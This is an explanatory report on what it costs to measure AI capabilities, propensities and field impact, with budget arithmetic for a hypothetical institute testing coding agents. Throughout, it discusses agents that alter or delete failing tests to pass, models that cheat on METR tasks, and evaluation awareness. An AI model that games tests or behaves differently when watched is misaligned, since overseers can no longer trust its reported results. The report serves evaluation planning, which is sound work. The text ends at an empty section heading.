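# What it costs to measure AI capabilities, behavioural tendencies and effects in the world, and how to divide a measurement budget

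## Three kinds of measurement and the parts of their cost

AI evaluation measures what AI systems can do (capability), how they tend to behave (propensity), and what changes for the people and organisations that use them (field impact). Developers evaluate a model before they release it, government institutes and independent groups run their own checks, and companies test products before they buy. Nobody has the money to measure everything about every system, so anyone planning an evaluation needs to know what each kind of measurement costs and where the money goes.

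Take an imaginary institute with $1 million and twelve months to spend on coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct software with little supervision. Programmers check software with automated tests, small programs that report whether the code does what it should. An agent that cannot get its code past a test can sometimes reach the same "pass" by changing the test. The institute and its budget are illustrative; the behaviour is real. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a body whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, lists the removal of failing test assertions among the shortcuts that let a model score highly without solving the task. The institute could ask:

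- Can the agent finish programming tasks that take a skilled person several hours?
- How often does it alter tests that it cannot pass?
- Do firms that use it ship more defects?

### What the agent can do

A capability measurement tests what a system can do when it is given a task and helped to do its best. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Having the capability (competence) therefore differs from showing it on a particular occasion (performance). An agent that has the capability to complete a six-hour task may still fail because an instruction was unclear or a tool was missing.

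The usual instrument is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Unlike a plain chatbot, an agent uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, and chooses its own next step in a loop until it stops. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the tools, memory and loop. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the first prompt to the end.

Elicitation means getting a model's best performance, for example by rewording the instructions, changing the scaffold or allowing more reasoning. The International Network treats it as an experiment in its own right and recommends dividing the tasks into separate sets, with two to five tasks for a first look by hand, 70 to 80% for tuning, and 20 to 30% for the reported score. These shares are a rule of thumb, and a very large benchmark would not need to set aside so much for tuning. On a benchmark of 100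 tasks, though, only 20 to 30 would count towards the published result, and the institute pays to build all 100.

### What the agent tends to do

A propensity measurement estimates how often a system shows a behaviour when it could act otherwise. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally describes capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do. Whether the system could act otherwise matters for the design, because an agent without permission to edit the test files cannot show whether it would have edited them.

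The end result is often enough to score a capability but rarely enough to score a propensity, because passing tests look the same whether the agent repaired the code or deleted the failing test. Someone has to read the transcript. At scale, this is usually a model judge, a language model that scores transcripts against a written rubric. The International Network advises evaluators to check the judge against human judgements on a representative sample, which adds human hours to a seemingly automatic process.

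The two measurements also conflict. Altered tests contaminate a capability score, and one remedy is to lock the test files. But locking them prevents the tampering that the propensity study is meant to measure. The institute can build two environments, or build one with the test files unlocked and score each rollout twice, once for honest success and once for tampering.

A further difference shows up in the mathematics. Item response theory, the branch of psychometrics that many evaluators borrow from, gives the probability that a system succeeds at a task as

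P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve, and σ the S-shaped logistic function. More ability never lowers the chance of success. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that this is the wrong shape for a tendency, since too little of one can do as much damage as too much. In their model θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely when θ lies within a band from b₁ to b₂. Leaving out a scaling factor, they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

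P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Test editing is a fairly good example of this. An agent has to edit a test when the specification has changed and the old test is wrong, but an agent that edits tests freely will cheat. So the institute must decide which edits count as tampering before it measures how often agents tamper.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also object to the single overall rate that most propensity studies report, because it changes with the mix of situations and doesn't separate tendency from ability. Suppose two agents each tamper in 30% of the runs in which they are stuck. If one gets stuck on half its tasks and the other on a tenth, their overall tampering rates are 15% and 3%, and the fivefold gap is due entirely to capability. The denominator should be the number of runs in which the agent could not pass, but this is hard to determine because an agent that tampers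 early leaves no record of whether it would have succeeded without tampering.

### What happens when firms use it

A field-impact measurement is a study of what changes for people, firms or institutions when a system is actually used. It covers both of the layers that *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) places beyond capability: the people who interact with a system, and the economy, institutions and environment around it. Some effects appear only after repeated exposure, and others only when a system is used at large scale. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (2023) found no consensus on what counts as a social impact or how to evaluate it.

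Rollouts alone can't show whether an agent's habit of altering tests leads to defects for customers, because that also depends on how firms review its work. Reviewers at a firm may catch every altered test before release, in which case the habit does customers no harm. Or the firm may relax its reviews because the tests keep passing, and then even a rare habit becomes harmful. The unit of observation here is a developer, a team or a firm, and the study needs a comparison that accounts for how firms that adopt coding agents probably already differed from the others. Controlled trials, in which some people work with AI and others without it, also belong to this kind of measurement.

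The three kinds of measurement inform one another. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats capability tests as a way to find out what hazards a system poses, and propensity tests as a way to find out how likely its capabilities are to cause harm. Field studies then show whether the harm occurs.

### Where the money goes

Every measurement has one cost that comes before the first result and another that comes with each result:

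total = F + m × n × c

F is the fixed cost, c the cost of one more observation, n the number of observations per model version, and m the number of versions.

F covers designing tasks, building the agent's environments, obtaining access, and timing skilled people on the same tasks to calibrate their difficulty. Part of it grows with the number of tasks but not with the number of runs. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) estimates one such cost, that of having an AI agent check each task for faults. Samples of ten audits from each of six benchmarks gave a mean of roughly $0.60 a task, and auditing a 500-task benchmark would cost $200 to $400. These estimates include the auditing model's tokens but not the cost of repairing faulty tasks.

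Models can also write test items. Romero and colleagues had one language model write 8,376 three-option items covering 28 propensities and another model rate them. The rater's range of tendency for an item exactly matched the one the writing model had recorded in 30.5% of cases, and was within one level at both ends in 83.2%. F can therefore be low for some propensity tests, at least those in question form, although validation still costs something and may show that the test is flawed.

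For an agent, c is mostly the cost of model calls. Each step takes at least one call and a task can run to dozens of steps (*EarlyEval*, 2026), so one agent task costs far more than one exam question. Running SWE-bench Verified, a software-engineering benchmark of 500 tasks, once with a frontier model costs several hundred dollars. Judging also adds to c. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark of how agent systems with several users handle private information, reported an average cost of about $0.24 a run for producing and judging a transcript. A single agent cost $0.084 a run, and a centrally coordinated group of agents cost $0.406. The judges made about 5.6 times as many calls as the agents under test but did not account for most of the cost.

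The value of c also changes over time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of running models fell while the overall cost of benchmarking rose. The average cost of SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly level, but some models cost thousands of dollars to test. In a field study, c is a participant's pay or the work of extracting one firm's defect records.

The product m × n grows quickly. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) describes a public leaderboard, Terminal-Bench 2.0, on which each agent attempts 89 tasks five times, so n is 445. The leaderboard held 101 agents at the time, for a total of 44,945 rollouts. Those agents used 23 different scaffolds, and changing the scaffold can affect the result, so m should count combinations of model and scaffold.

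Evaluators express the precision of an estimate as a confidence interval, a range around the estimate that allows for chance variation in the sample. A method for 95% intervals captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. More observations (a larger n) narrow the interval, and distinguishing a rate of one in a thousand from zero takes far more of them than distinguishing one in three from zero.

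Some work doesn't fit neatly under any of the letters. Elicitation, for example, has to be redone for each new model. The simplest way to account for it is to spread its cost over the n observations made on that version, which raises c.

### Useful life, time and access

The formula leaves out three limits on a measurement. One is how long the instrument stays useful. Benchmarks saturate, which means the strongest models all score too high for the results to distinguish them. Benchmark tasks also leak into training data, after which a good score may reflect memorisation. An instrument's useful life limits m. If the institute tests one new version a month, an instrument that lasts a year spreads F over twelve versions, and one that lasts three months spreads it over three.

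Measurement also takes calendar time. The institute can run rollouts in parallel on as many machines as it can rent, but a defect has to ship, reach a customer and lead to a complaint, which takes time whatever the budget. Even laboratory tests need weeks. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for providers of general-purpose AI models, gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most systemic risks and evaluation methods.

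Measurement also requires access to models and data. Providers that sign the Code promise adequate access to the model for their evaluation teams and for the outside evaluators who take part in their risk assessment. This can include the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. An institute without such an arrangement has to negotiate for access and may not get it. Every software firm may also refuse to share its defect records, whatever the institute offers to pay.

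### Three meanings of "cheap"

People who call a measurement cheap may be referring to the cost of the next observation (c), the cost of one estimate at a stated precision (F + n × c), or the cost per model version over the life of the instrument (F/m + n × c). The same three measurements can rank differently depending on which cost is used, as the table shows with hypothetical numbers in arbitrary units. In the table, n is the number of observations each study needs for a usable answer.

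| Measurement | F | c | n | Next observation | One estimate | Each of ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | 3,000 | 2 | 100 | 2 | 3,200 | 500 |
| Propensity test | 500 | 1 | 2,000 | 1 | 2,500 | 2,050 |
| Small user study | 200 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 2,200 | 2,020 |

The propensity test costs least per observation, the user study costs least for a single estimate, and the capability test costs least per version once ten versions share its fixed cost. This order could easily change. If the behaviour were common enough for 200 runs to suffice, the propensity test would cost least on all three measures (1, 700 and 250). Defects and task success are also different things to learn about, and comparing prices leaves out what a usable answer about each would be worth to someone with a decision to make.

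### The usual view

Most people who plan this work start from a simple ranking in which capability measurement is cheap and automatic, propensity measurement needs realistic settings and very large samples, and field-impact measurement needs long studies and access to deployments.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the American standards agency in January 2026, recommends automated benchmarks as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. Realism matters when measuring behavioural tendencies because models may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test, a problem known as evaluation awareness. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* surveyed the evaluations available by October 2023 and found few that went beyond the capability layer.

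That last finding is weaker support than it looks, because the survey attributes the clustering partly to what developers had chosen to publish when they announced new models. Field studies may be scarce as much because of habit as because of price. The International Network also warns that automation draws evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily. Capability measurement may look cheap partly because people have mostly measured the capabilities that are cheap to measure, and testing a model on a programming task of several hours may not be cheap.

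In the formula's terms, the usual view is that the main cost is c for capability, n for propensity, and time and access for field impact. This could be wrong for capability if long tasks need expensive human baselines, which raise F. It could be wrong for propensity if agents tamper often, because a smaller n would then be enough, and for field impact if firms already keep the right records and will share them. The institute needs to know which of these conditions hold before it divides its $1 million.

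## What a capability benchmark costs to build, run and replace

Evaluators pay to write a capability benchmark's tasks, to run each new model on it, and to replace it when models score too high for it to distinguish between them. Running costs are the best documented, and they depend heavily on what the model has to do.

### What one pass costs

Even a fixed question set, where the model just answers each question in turn, can be expensive to run. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives the costs of HELM, a broad set of language-model tests that Stanford released in 2022. Testing one model cost between $85 and $10,926 in API charges, the fees for using a model on its provider's servers. Models run on the evaluators' own chips took 540 to 4,200 GPU-hours. The total for testing 30 models in 42 scenarios was roughly $100,000.

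Agents cost more to evaluate because they make many model calls per task. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web navigation, scientific work and customer service. Their 21,730 rollouts cost about $40,000, or roughly $1.84 each. An evaluation cost $13 on average on ScienceAgentBench, which covers data analysis, and over $450 on Online Mind2Web, where agents carry out tasks on websites. The team did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000, half the cost of all 21,730 rollouts.

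The $40,000 covers computing but not the engineers' time. Setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week before the team wrote shared software for this. Running the tasks one after another could take weeks, but running them in parallel on hundreds of rented machines cut that to hours. Kapoor and colleagues also paid for results they had to throw away. One scaffold for a customer-service benchmark contained examples from the benchmark itself, and they noticed only after finishing the runs.

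Some benchmarks require the evaluator, or the agent, to train models. The Well is a collection of physics simulations for scientific machine learning. According to Hugging Face, testing a new model design on it requires a 12-hour training run on an H100 (a data-centre GPU) for each combination of 16 datasets and five learning rates. The 80 runs take 960 GPU-hours and cost about $2,400 at $2.50 an hour. MLE-bench gives an agent 24 hours on a smaller GPU for each of 75 machine-learning competitions. One attempt at the whole set takes 1,800 GPU-hours and costs about $5,500 with OpenAI's o1-preview model. Testing six models with three attempts each would cost about $100,000.

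*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which asks agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, is one of the most expensive agent benchmarks with a published cost. A 12-hour attempt at one paper with OpenAI's o1 model cost about $400 in API charges, or $8,000 for all 20. Grading with a model judge cost $66 per attempt, or $1,320 in all, which brings the total to $9,320. Hugging Face rounds this up to about $9,500. Neither total seems to include the GPU each agent worked on, which would add about $360 at Hugging Face's rate of $1.50 an hour.

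Starace and colleagues also released a lighter version that grades the agent's code without running it. It needs no GPU, and they expected to spend about $4,000 on running the agent and $10 a paper on judging. But o1's results on the two versions correlated at only 0.48, so the cheaper version only roughly predicts results on the full one.

Agents have since become cheaper, so grading now accounts for much of the cost of running PaperBench. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports average agent costs of $4.90 to $54.90 a paper. Grading all 20 papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cost about $832, or $41.60 a paper, which was more than most of the agents cost.

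### Model, scaffold and token budget

Providers charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. They charge less for text that the model has recently read and kept in a cache, which matters for agents because an agent rereads its own history at every step. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, calculate the cost of one model call as

C = (I − R − W)p_I + R·p_R + W·p_W + O·p_O

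where I is the number of input tokens, R the number read from the cache, W the number written to it, and O the number of output tokens. Each p is the price of one token of that type.

The cost of running a benchmark depends on the combination of model, scaffold and token or time limit. The model determines the price per token. In September 2025, a million input tokens cost $15 with Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The number of tokens depends on all three. The scaffold controls how much history is resent and how often the model retries, and the limit determines when the evaluator stops the run.

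On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* found costs ranging from $0.08 per task with DeepSeek R1 to $32 per task with Claude Opus 4.1 at high reasoning effort. On Online Mind2Web, Kapoor and colleagues paid $171 to run GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold and $1,577 to run Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use. The cheaper combination scored two percentage points higher. Because both the model and the scaffold changed, we can't tell from this comparison which of them caused the ninefold difference in cost.

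A larger token budget doesn't reliably improve the score either. When Kapoor and colleagues compared higher and lower reasoning effort, the higher setting gave an equal or lower score in 21 of 36 cases. In PaperBench, o1 made most of its progress in the first hour of a 36-hour run. Removing an agent's ability to quit early raised o1's average score from 13.2% to 24.4% but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 21.0% to 16.1%. An evaluator who wants each model's best performance has to pay to try several settings, and can't assume that the most expensive one will score highest.

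Published costs also need checking. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated the costs of 333 runs from the leaderboard's token logs. The median published cost was right, but one in twenty was at least five times too high at standard prices, and the worst was 11.7 times too high ($489.29 instead of $41.76). In the worst cases, the logs appear to have counted cached tokens twice. For 16 runs with OpenAI's o3, the leaderboard used a price from before an 80% cut. The frequently quoted cost of $2,828 for a single pass over the GAIA benchmark comes from an o3 run. If that run was among the 16, the same tokens would cost about $566 at the newer price.

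### What repeats buy

An agent may complete a task today and fail it tomorrow, even if the model, scaffold and instructions stay the same. Hugging Face describes a customer-service benchmark on which success fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all eight runs. Most of the leaderboard's $40,000 paid for single runs, and running everything eight times would cost 8 × $40,000 = $320,000.

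Whether the eight runs are worth the money depends on the question being asked. If every task had the same 60% chance of success, an agent would pass all eight runs on only 0.6⁸ = 1.7% of tasks. The reported 25% means that the agent is much more reliable on some tasks than on others. If half the tasks had a 90% chance of success and half had a 30% chance, the average would still be 60%, but the agent would pass all eight runs on about 22% of tasks, close to the reported figure.

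Now suppose a benchmark has N tasks like these and the evaluator runs each one k times. The standard error of the average score, which is the typical size of its chance error, is

√[(V_between + V_within / k) / N]

V_between is the variance in success rates between tasks (0.09 in this example), and V_within is the average variance between runs of the same task (0.15). With 50 tasks and one run of each, the standard error is 6.9 percentage points. Eight runs of each task reduce it to 4.7 points. Spending the same money on one run each of 400 different tasks would reduce it to 2.4 points, because repeated runs don't reduce the error that comes from which tasks were included in the benchmark.

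Repeats help more when an evaluator only wants to compare two agents on the same fixed tasks. V_between then no longer contributes to the error, and eight runs cut each agent's error from 5.5 points to 1.9. Repeats are also the only way to measure consistency, because a single success doesn't show whether the agent would succeed again.

The number of tasks also limits how small a difference between agents a benchmark can detect. When two agents each attempt the same tasks once, only the tasks that one passes and the other fails help show which is better. If all m of these disagreements favour the same agent, the probability of a result at least that lopsided by chance is 2 × (1/2)^m. Five disagreements give 6.3% and six give 3.1%, so Srinivasan and Menzies conclude that an evaluator needs at least six to meet the usual 5% threshold. On 48 coding tasks, that means a gap of at least 12.5 percentage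 points. With a realistic pattern of disagreements, the gap must be about 20.7 points for an 80% chance of detecting it.

In their data, the best coding agent cost $170.78 a pass and another cost $34.16. The more expensive agent scored 14.6 points higher, though after correction for the number of comparisons the difference could still have been due to chance. The cheaper agent may well be worse, but an evaluator would need more tasks to find out.

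### Running fewer tasks, or shorter ones

The cost of running question sets proved easy to reduce. Most questions do little to distinguish models, because nearly all models get them right or nearly all get them wrong. By Hugging Face's account, researchers cut the computing needed for HELM by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking of models. Others used 100 questions to estimate scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam of about 14,000 questions, with an error of about 2%.

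The same idea works less well for agents. A task with a success rate of p gives information about an agent's ability in proportion to p(1 − p), which is highest at 50%. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* therefore kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved. This removed 44 to 70% of the tasks, a reduction of 1.8 to 3.3 times (Hugging Face gives 2 to 3.5 times). An agent benchmark often has only dozens or a few hundred tasks, so there is less to remove, and each remaining task still needs a full rollout.

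The reduced set of tasks mostly preserves the order of the agents. In the hardest setting for ranking, where agents used a scaffold that had played no part in choosing the tasks, the best selection method for each benchmark still put about 90% of pairs in the right order. Predictions of the actual scores were much worse. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* recommends collecting full results from five to ten agents before relying on the filter, and from closer to fifteen for stable comparisons. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, only four of 65 tasks fell in the middle band, and the method failed.

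Skipping hard tasks also lowers the average cost of an attempt. Srinivasan and Menzies found that the hardest coding tasks cost $4.38 an attempt and the mid-difficulty ones $2.59, because agents spend a long time failing at the hardest tasks. I calculate from their figures that the 27 mid-difficulty tasks made up 56% of the benchmark but about 44% of its cost.

The evaluator saves more than you would expect from the task count, but a firm using those tasks to forecast its own bills would underestimate by about 20%.

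Sometimes the absolute score matters, for instance when a safety rule applies above a fixed level. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) selects tasks using only their descriptions, without past results. Its most accurate method sorts tasks into categories, based on features such as software project and text length, and takes one from each category in turn. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified, running 100 of the 500 tasks cut the cost from $225 to $47, and the estimated success rate was off by 0.8 percentage points. This is a favourable case, since 100 tasks drawn at random would have a standard error of about 4 points for an agent that passes about 73% of tasks, and the category method had the lowest median error on only five of the ten benchmarks.

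A firm that only needs to choose an agent can save much more. In successive halving, the evaluator spends the same small sum testing each candidate, drops the worse half, and repeats with the survivors. Srinivasan and Menzies replayed this on old results from 34 runs that had cost $5,400 in total. Spending $354, or 6.55%, was enough to meet their target of picking an affordable agent statistically indistinguishable from the best affordable one in 80% of cases. The firm learns little about the agents dropped early, however. The calculation also assumes that the evaluator knows each task's cost before running it. Successive halving was the cheapest method, or tied for cheapest, on all seven benchmarks under that assumption, but the cheapest on only four without it.

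The remaining option is to stop runs early. *EarlyEval* trains two small classifiers on earlier agents' runs, one to predict success and one to predict failure, and stops a run when either classifier's confidence is high enough. This saved 13 to 26% of steps on three benchmarks. Agents' success rates changed by one to two points on average, and their rankings stayed almost the same.

| Method | What it preserves | Reported saving | What it needs |
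|---|---|---|---|
| Small subset of a question set | Ranking of models | 100 to 200 times less computing | Fixed questions with short answers |
| Mid-difficulty tasks only | Ranking of agents | 44–70% of tasks | Full results from 5 to 15 earlier agents |
| Tasks spread over categories | Approximate absolute score | 80% of tasks | Task descriptions |
| Successive halving | A competitive choice of agent | About 93% of spending on one coding benchmark | Task costs known in advance |
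| Early stopping | Approximate score and ranking | 13–26% of steps | Many earlier transcripts |

Early stopping would be a poor choice for the institute if it also wants to use the rollouts to look for tampering. An agent that is about to fail may be about to edit the tests, and the classifier would end the run before the agent could edit them.

Benchmarks that involve training models have no comparable shortcut, since the trained model is what they test. With any type of benchmark, though, evaluators can save money by reusing data from runs that others have already paid for. Kapoor and colleagues published all their agents' logs, and both *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* and *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* reused that data.

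### Falling prices and rising bills

*The Price of Progress* estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, the cost of running the newest and strongest models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they were larger and reasoned for longer. The estimate for software engineering is the least certain because it is based on only 21 price points from 19 models.

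Which trend applies depends on which models the evaluator tests. Suppose a pass costs $800 today. If the trends continued for a year, testing a model that does as well as today's would then cost $80 to $160, and testing a model at the new frontier would cost $2,400 to $14,400. A firm that wants to know whether a cheap agent is good enough can expect its bill to fall, but a government institute that has to test each new frontier model can't.

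Prices from June 2026 suggest that the top of that range is too high for established coding benchmarks. *EarlyEval* cites costs of $715, $760 and $935 for three frontier models to complete one pass over SWE-bench Verified with the OpenHands scaffold. On SWE-bench Multimodal, where the issues involve images, the same models cost between $641 and $2,270. Newer benchmarks with longer tasks will probably raise costs faster than the older ones do.

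### Building the tasks

Writing a good task and finding out how hard it is both take experts' time. For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues spent several weeks per paper writing a grading scheme with one of the paper's original authors. They found it hard to train other people to do this well. They also hired eight machine learning PhD students and graduates to attempt four of the papers, as a baseline for the agents' scores.

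METR, an evaluation organisation in Berkeley, depends on human attempts even more. It reports a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes, so every task needs a human completion time. HCAST, METR's main collection of software tasks, draws on 563 human baselines that took more than 1,500 hours in total, or about 2.7 hours each.

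A METR researcher commenting on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* wrote that METR had spent over $150,000 on baselines, and additional money on rewards for task writers and on infrastructure. If that sum and the 1,500 hours cover the same work, an hour of baselining cost about $100. The researcher also said that METR had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars, because good tasks are expensive.

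Longer tasks raise the price quickly. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. One attempt is rarely enough, because people give up or fail. A simple estimate for one task is

baseline cost = r × H × w / s

where r is the number of successful attempts wanted, H the hours per attempt, w the hourly wage and s the share of attempts that succeed. With three successes, 160 hours, $50 an hour and half the attempts succeeding, one task costs $48,000. Twenty such tasks would cost $960,000, nearly the institute's whole budget. This is a little too high if people who fail stop early, and too low if experts want more than the minimum wage METR offers.

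Evaluators can save money by estimating task times instead of measuring them, but the estimates may be poor. The HCAST contributor's own task never had a successful baseline, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited, and both earned more if the number was higher. METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 for the hard version. Measured times are also biased. METR mostly stopped attempts at eight hours and averaged only the successful ones, which makes long tasks look shorter than they are. In the contributor's reanalysis, though, leaving out the tasks with estimated times hardly changed METR's overall trend.

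Money alone doesn't solve the problem. Lee points out that few experienced programmers can take several weeks away from their jobs. The METR researcher in the HCAST discussion wanted 170 high-quality private tasks and said there had not been enough time to make them. METR staff say that most tasks of more than 16 hours aren't fully self-contained. A programmer on a long project asks colleagues questions and changes the plan along the way, which is hard to reproduce in a test that a computer can score. METR and the research group Epoch AI built a set of long coding tasks, MirrorCode, but models had partly saturated it before it was finished.

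The shortage of long tasks makes the results very uncertain. Lee reports a 95% range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR's Joel Becker told him that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR has since said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Adding one good long task would help METR far more than running the short ones another thousand times.

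### Replacing the benchmark

Benchmarks used to last longer. The best model scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so scores levelled off at around 93%, and developers have since stopped reporting them.

FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, lasted about 14 months. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. In June 2026, Epoch AI had updated the benchmark to address errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The update left 43 of the original 50 problems in Tier 4, so the first and last scores come from slightly different sets.

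Faults can end a benchmark's useful life before saturation does. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed. The Decoder, in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, reports that at least 59.4% of these problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the full benchmark is faulty. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Auditors have found many faulty items in SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same kind.

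Cheating can also make a score much less informative. METR's time-horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranges from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR treats runs in which the model cheated. More runs wouldn't narrow that range. Someone has to read the transcripts and decide what counts as success, as the institute's tampering study also requires.

A short life makes the building cost much more important. Suppose a benchmark costs $600,000 to build and stays useful for 15 months. Each useful month costs

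$600,000 / 15 = $40,000

before anyone has run a model. If the institute tests one new model a month with eight passes at $800 each, running costs $6,400 and the total is $46,400, of which building accounts for 86%. Halving the price of rollouts would save $3,200 a month. Making the benchmark last 30 months instead of 15 would save $20,000.

The institute would do worse than this because its programme lasts only twelve months. If building the benchmark took six months, the institute would have six months to use it before the money ran out, at a cost of $100,000 per month of use. Other groups could keep using the benchmark afterwards, which is a good argument for sharing the cost with them.

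### The institute's capability study

The institute should therefore start with existing benchmarks. A pass over a set of coding tasks costs about $800, which is close to the average of the three June 2026 prices for SWE-bench Verified. It is also close to what *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* gives as the median cost of running one agent on a whole group of smaller benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. For ten models and eight repeats,

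$800 × 8 × 10 = $64,000

or 6.4% of the budget. With 500 tasks per pass, that buys 40,000 rollouts. Staff time, the checking of faulty tasks and any tuning of the scaffold come on top.

The first pass over all ten models costs $8,000, and the other seven passes cost $56,000. If the tasks resemble the earlier example, with half at a 90% success rate and half at 30%, the extra passes reduce the standard error of each score from 2.2 points to 1.5. That is a modest improvement for the money if the institute only wants an average score. Eight passes are easier to justify if it wants to know how consistently each agent succeeds, or if it leaves the test files unlocked and checks the same transcripts for tampering.

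The institute should also keep a reserve in case prices rise. If it tests ten frontier models spread evenly over the year and the cost of a pass triples in that time, the total would be about $117,000. If the cost rises eighteenfold, the top of the range in *The Price of Progress*, the total would be about $376,000, and the institute would have to cut repeats or drop models.

The $64,000 doesn't pay for any new long tasks. If existing benchmarks have too few tasks that take several hours, the institute could add ten eight-hour tasks with three successful baselines each. At $50 an hour, and if half the attempts succeed, the baselines would cost $24,000, not counting the time of the people who write and check the tasks.

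## How many runs it takes to estimate a rare behaviour

The institute wants to know how often a coding agent alters tests that it cannot pass. If the agent does so in about one run in ten, 384 runs are enough to estimate the rate to within three percentage points. At an assumed $2 for each graded rollout, they cost $768. Sample size only becomes a serious expense when the behaviour is rare, or when the institute wants evidence that it is rare. (The $2 pays for both the agent and the judge.)

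### The rule of three

Suppose an agent tampers with tests at a rate p, and the outcome of one run has no bearing on the next. The probability that n runs contain no tampering is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after n clean runs, we look for the p that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

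p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 1 in 1,000.

| Rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Cost for one model | Cost for ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $600 | $6,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $60,000 | $600,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $600,000 | $6,000,000 |

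The same arithmetic applies to measuring the capabilities of very reliable systems. A researcher at METR estimates that finding the length of task a model completes 99% of the time would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, which matches 3/0.01. The share of faulty tasks would have to be far below 1%, or the failures they cause would obscure the model's own.

The table applies only if no run shows the behaviour. A single case raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, and the institute would then need about 4,700 runs to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. Even a fairly safe agent, one that tampers on average once in 10,000 runs, has a 26% chance of tampering at least once in 3,000.

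Estimating a rate takes many more runs than ruling one out. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, then 3,000 runs contain three cases on average, and three cases are compatible with any rate from 0.2 to 2.9 in 1,000. Precision depends on the number of cases, and estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 96 of them. That requires 96,000 runs, which cost $192,000 for one model.

### Comparing two models

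A buyer or regulator often wants to know which of two models tampers less. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two small rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% threshold, the number of runs for each model is roughly

n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

If one model tampers in 1 run in 1,000 and the other in 1 in 2,000, telling the two rates apart takes about 47,000 runs of each model, which would cost $188,000 in total. Even a tenfold difference, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, takes about 10,700 runs of each model.

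Smaller samples often contain no examples of a rare behaviour. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares models before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. Two thousand rollouts per model typically contained no failures. When that happens, the rule of three implies that both failure rates are probably below 1.5 in 1,000, but the runs can't show whether fine-tuning made failures rarer.

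### Ten cases in 122 runs

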